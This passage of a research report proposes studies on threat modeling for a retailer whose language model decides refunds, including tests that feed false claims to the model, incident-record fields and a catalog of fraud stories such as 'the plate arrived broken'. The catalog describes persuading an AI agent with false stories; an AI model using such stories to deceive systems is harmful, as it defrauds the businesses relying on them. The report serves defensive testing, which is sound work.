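3. Have teams apply different threat modeling methods to the same refund process. This would show which methods are worth the time.
4. Build a catalog of false stories for each type of decision, which would improve the tests a company runs.
5. Test ways of showing where people or software rely on unchecked output. This would mainly change how analysts draw the diagram.

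### Success rates with clerks as the comparison

Success rates from tests of agents don't, on their own, show how much more money a refund process loses when a model makes the decisions instead of clerks. Measuring that difference also requires figures for clerks who face the same claims.

The retailer could place fictitious orders in its live system and send the same refund claims to clerks, to the model, and to a model whose decisions a clerk reviews. Refunds would go to cards the retailer controls. Clerks are more careful when they know about a test, so the retailer should tell them that one will happen in the next few months but not when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results.

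Suppose clerks approve 10% of false claims and the model approves 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study needs about 685 false claims for each arrangement. If it adds an equal number of honest claims, the two arrangements that involve clerks would take about 183 hours of clerks' time at four minutes a claim, which would cost roughly $4,600 at $25 an hour. The claims should differ from each other and go to many clerks, so that one gullible clerk can't distort the result.

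The honest claims also measure errors that nobody provoked, which tests of agents often leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its catalog of 487 public events with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but 92 of the events in the catalog did not, and 87 of those caused real harm.

The retailer could use the result to decide which claims a clerk should see. A four-minute review costs about $1.67, so it pays for itself on claims above this amount:

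break-even amount = $1.67 / (share of claims that are false × difference in approval rates)

If 5% of claims are false and the model approves 60% of them while clerks approve 10%, the break-even amount is about $67, so the retailer's $100 limit would be too high. If the model approves only 15%, the break-even amount rises to about $667, and the retailer could let the model decide much larger claims. It might still want a lower limit in case a successful method spreads. The formula also ignores honest customers who are wrongly refused.

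### An incident record that includes the total number of cases

A count of failures means little without the total number of decisions. Forty wrongful refunds in a month would be 0.4% of the retailer's 10,000 automatic decisions, but 8% for a shop that makes 500. Companies also need to know what failed each time and what it cost.

The public databases are large but weren't designed for this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, plus 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and has people review them before adding them, had 1,460 incidents. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, such databases contain only what somebody published or volunteered, and few retailers announce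 that they paid a false claim.

MITRE runs a more private system, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which gives trusted contributors anonymized data about real incidents (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*). Anyone can submit a report.

The table compares what the published descriptions of these records list. MITRE's description dates from 2024, so its form may have changed.

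| Record | Permissions | Failed checks | Losses | Total cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor | Not listed | Not listed | Type and severity of harm | Not listed |
| AI Incident Database | Optional label for autonomy | Optional technical cause | Optional category of harm | Not listed |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Affected system, but not its permissions | How someone detected the incident | Affected users, but no amount | Not listed |
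| Agent Incident Registry | Unknown in all 487 records | Outcome unstated in 390 records | Too few figures to analyze | Not available |

The AI Incident Database gets its optional labels from several classification schemes, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that nobody had applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

The Agent Incident Registry shows that adding fields isn't enough. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record which tools each agent could use and whether its safeguards held, but their public sources rarely contained this information. Of their 487 records, 285 are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, and only five of those 285 involved real harm. The registry also counts an attack campaign once, however many victims it had, so the theft of 20,225 Instagram accounts would be one record, as would a single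 dishonest discount. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected.

The missing information has to come from companies that route decisions through language models. Ten of them could each audit 300 random decisions a month and submit the results anonymously, perhaps through MITRE. For each wrong decision, they would report the permission the model used, the check that failed or was missing, and the loss. They would also report how many decisions the model made that month. After a year, researchers would have 36,000 audited decisions and, if 1% were wrong, 360 failures to classify. Companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the error rate across all companies could be higher.

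If missing software checks caused most of the losses, companies should add those checks before paying for a model that is harder to fool. If most of the losses came from false claims within the limits, companies should spend more of the budget on inspecting returned goods.

### A controlled comparison of methods

Earlier experiments suggest that teams using STRIDE miss many threats. In the most detailed one, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyze an online publishing system for newspapers (*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*). The students overlooked 64% to 69% of the threats, and 19% to 24% of the threats they reported were wrong. They found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realize how many threats they had missed.

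Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated an experiment that compared checking each element of a diagram with checking each interaction between elements. Their results were worse than the original ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong threats among those reported | Threats missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scandariato and colleagues | 57 students | 19% to 24% | 64% to 69% |
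| Original comparison of two STRIDE variants | 110 students | 38% by element, 42% by interaction | Significantly different between the variants |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 60% by element, 57% by interaction | Not measured |

Mbaka and Tuma used smaller teams and gave them about half as much time. At least one team in each of the two groups also listed many threats without the required description or assumptions, and these counted as errors.

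Professionals may do better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared STRIDE with a variant that concentrates on the most serious risks, using one team of professionals for each. Neither team reported a wrong threat, but 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 threats had too little detail to assess. Two teams are also too few to compare the methods.

These figures don't show how many refund frauds a team would miss, because Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's own catalog. A customer's lie about a broken plate would probably not be in that catalog, so a team could overlook it without it being counted as a miss.

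A better experiment would plant 20 failures in a working copy of a refund process. Five could be missing software checks, five excessive permissions, five false claims that the process accepts, and five wrong promises. Some teams would use STRIDE, others STRIDE with a fraud risk assessment, and others only the diagram and their own judgment, all with the same number of hours. The scorers wouldn't know which method a team had used. They could test any disputed threat on the working copy, so teams would also get credit for real failures that nobody had planted.

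The experiment needs many teams because teams vary widely in how many threats they overlook. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, one team overlooked two threats and another overlooked 52. With that much variation, detecting a 20-point improvement in the share of threats found would take about 25 teams per method. For three methods and teams of three, that is 225 people, so several universities would have to run the experiment in their courses. A smaller group of professionals should also take part, to show whether the students' results apply to them.

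If adding a fraud risk assessment helped teams find many more of the false claims in the same time, companies should bring in their fraud staff even if that leaves fewer hours for STRIDE. If the teams without a named method did just as well, companies could spend less time on frameworks and more on testing.

The same data could show whether two teams should work separately and combine their lists. Teams in the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study found an average of 36% of the threats. If two such teams found threats independently, together they would find about 59%. The real gain would be smaller because both teams would notice the obvious threats.

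### A catalog of persuasion threats

A company that wants to test its model with false claims has to invent them or rely on the memory of its staff. A shared catalog could list the stories people use for each type of decision, and the record that could expose each one:

| Decision | False claim | What could contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund for damage | The plate arrived broken | Nothing, until the plate comes back |
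| Refund for a missing parcel | The parcel never arrived | The courier's photograph or location data |
| Discount | A supervisor promised it | The supervisor's own record of approvals |
| New email address | The owner lost access to the old mailbox | The owner's response to a message sent to the phone on file |
| Late return | The customer was in hospital | Usually nothing the retailer has |

Cataloging the stories that fraudsters tell will take both fraud staff, who know the stories, and security staff, who know what the model can do once it accepts one as true. Help Net Security reported that the two groups have historically used different tools and terms. But MITRE brought them together to build its Fight Fraud Framework, so a joint catalog seems achievable. It should include a remedy for each story. The academic catalog *FIST* has 58 detection patterns but only 12 mitigations for its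 93 techniques.

Five companies could contribute 100 closed fraud cases each. Two people, one from fraud and one from security, would classify every case independently to check that the categories were clear. The researchers would build the catalog from half of the cases and count how many of the rest it covered. If 30 stories covered 80% of them, a small shop could test its chatbot with those 30 in a day or two. If many of the remaining cases didn't fit, companies would do better to use the time to track new tricks as they appear.

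A public catalog would also help fraudsters, so the researchers should publish the types of story but keep confidential the wording that works best against particular models.

### Showing who relies on unchecked output

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the Hamburg researchers who found gaps in three AI-specific methods, suggest research on covering the software supply chain, including outside models and code libraries, and on extracting some of this information automatically from source code and component lists. Their other suggestions include threat modeling checklists and prepared prompts for developers who write software with language models.

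Another proposal is to trace flawed output through a system and identify points where someone could intervene. It concerns developers who trust generated output too much, but it would also suit the refund desk, where clerks and payment software rely on the model.

The controlled comparison could test this with little extra work. Half the teams using each method would get a diagram with a label on every arrow naming who checks the data, and the other half would get a diagram without these labels. To make the test fair, the written description given to all teams would also say who checks the data. Analysts should add the labels routinely if they helped teams find more of the planted failures, but could leave them out if they made no difference.

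The retailer should also test whether its labels are true. Its software could log whether a clerk opened the photograph before approving a claim. If clerks did so in only 60% of cases, a label reading "clerk checks photograph" would be wrong for the other 40%. The log would not reveal cases where a clerk opened the photograph but didn't look at it carefully.

The same experiment could include a checklist as another condition. Testing supply chain coverage needs different planted failures, such as a supplier changing the model without telling the retailer. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also mention using language models to write and update threat models. That could save time, but somebody would have to check that output too.

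### Work by standards bodies and governments

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out an incident reporting form for the OECD with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The field for economic loss is optional, and the form has no field for permissions, failed checks or the total number of cases. The OECD plans to let people submit reports to its incident monitor, which would provide a way to test the form.

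The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies use the European Commission's template to report what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive cause in a later report. A serious incident involves harm such as death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights, so a false $60 refund would not count. California and New York also have reporting laws, but these cover dangerous failures of the most advanced models.

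The standards Sidhu and colleagues cite include ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both assign the main responsibility for monitoring to the organizations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system. These would include the retailer, even though it rents its model.

MITRE's work is closer to what a refund desk needs. Besides the Fight Fraud Framework, MITRE (2025) announced plans to more quickly share anonymized information about attacks and failures.

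None of these projects compares threat modeling methods or tests a model's performance against that of clerks, so universities and companies will probably have to organize those studies. Better incident records could come sooner, because the OECD allows others to adapt its form. A national authority could add the missing fields without waiting for a new international agreement.
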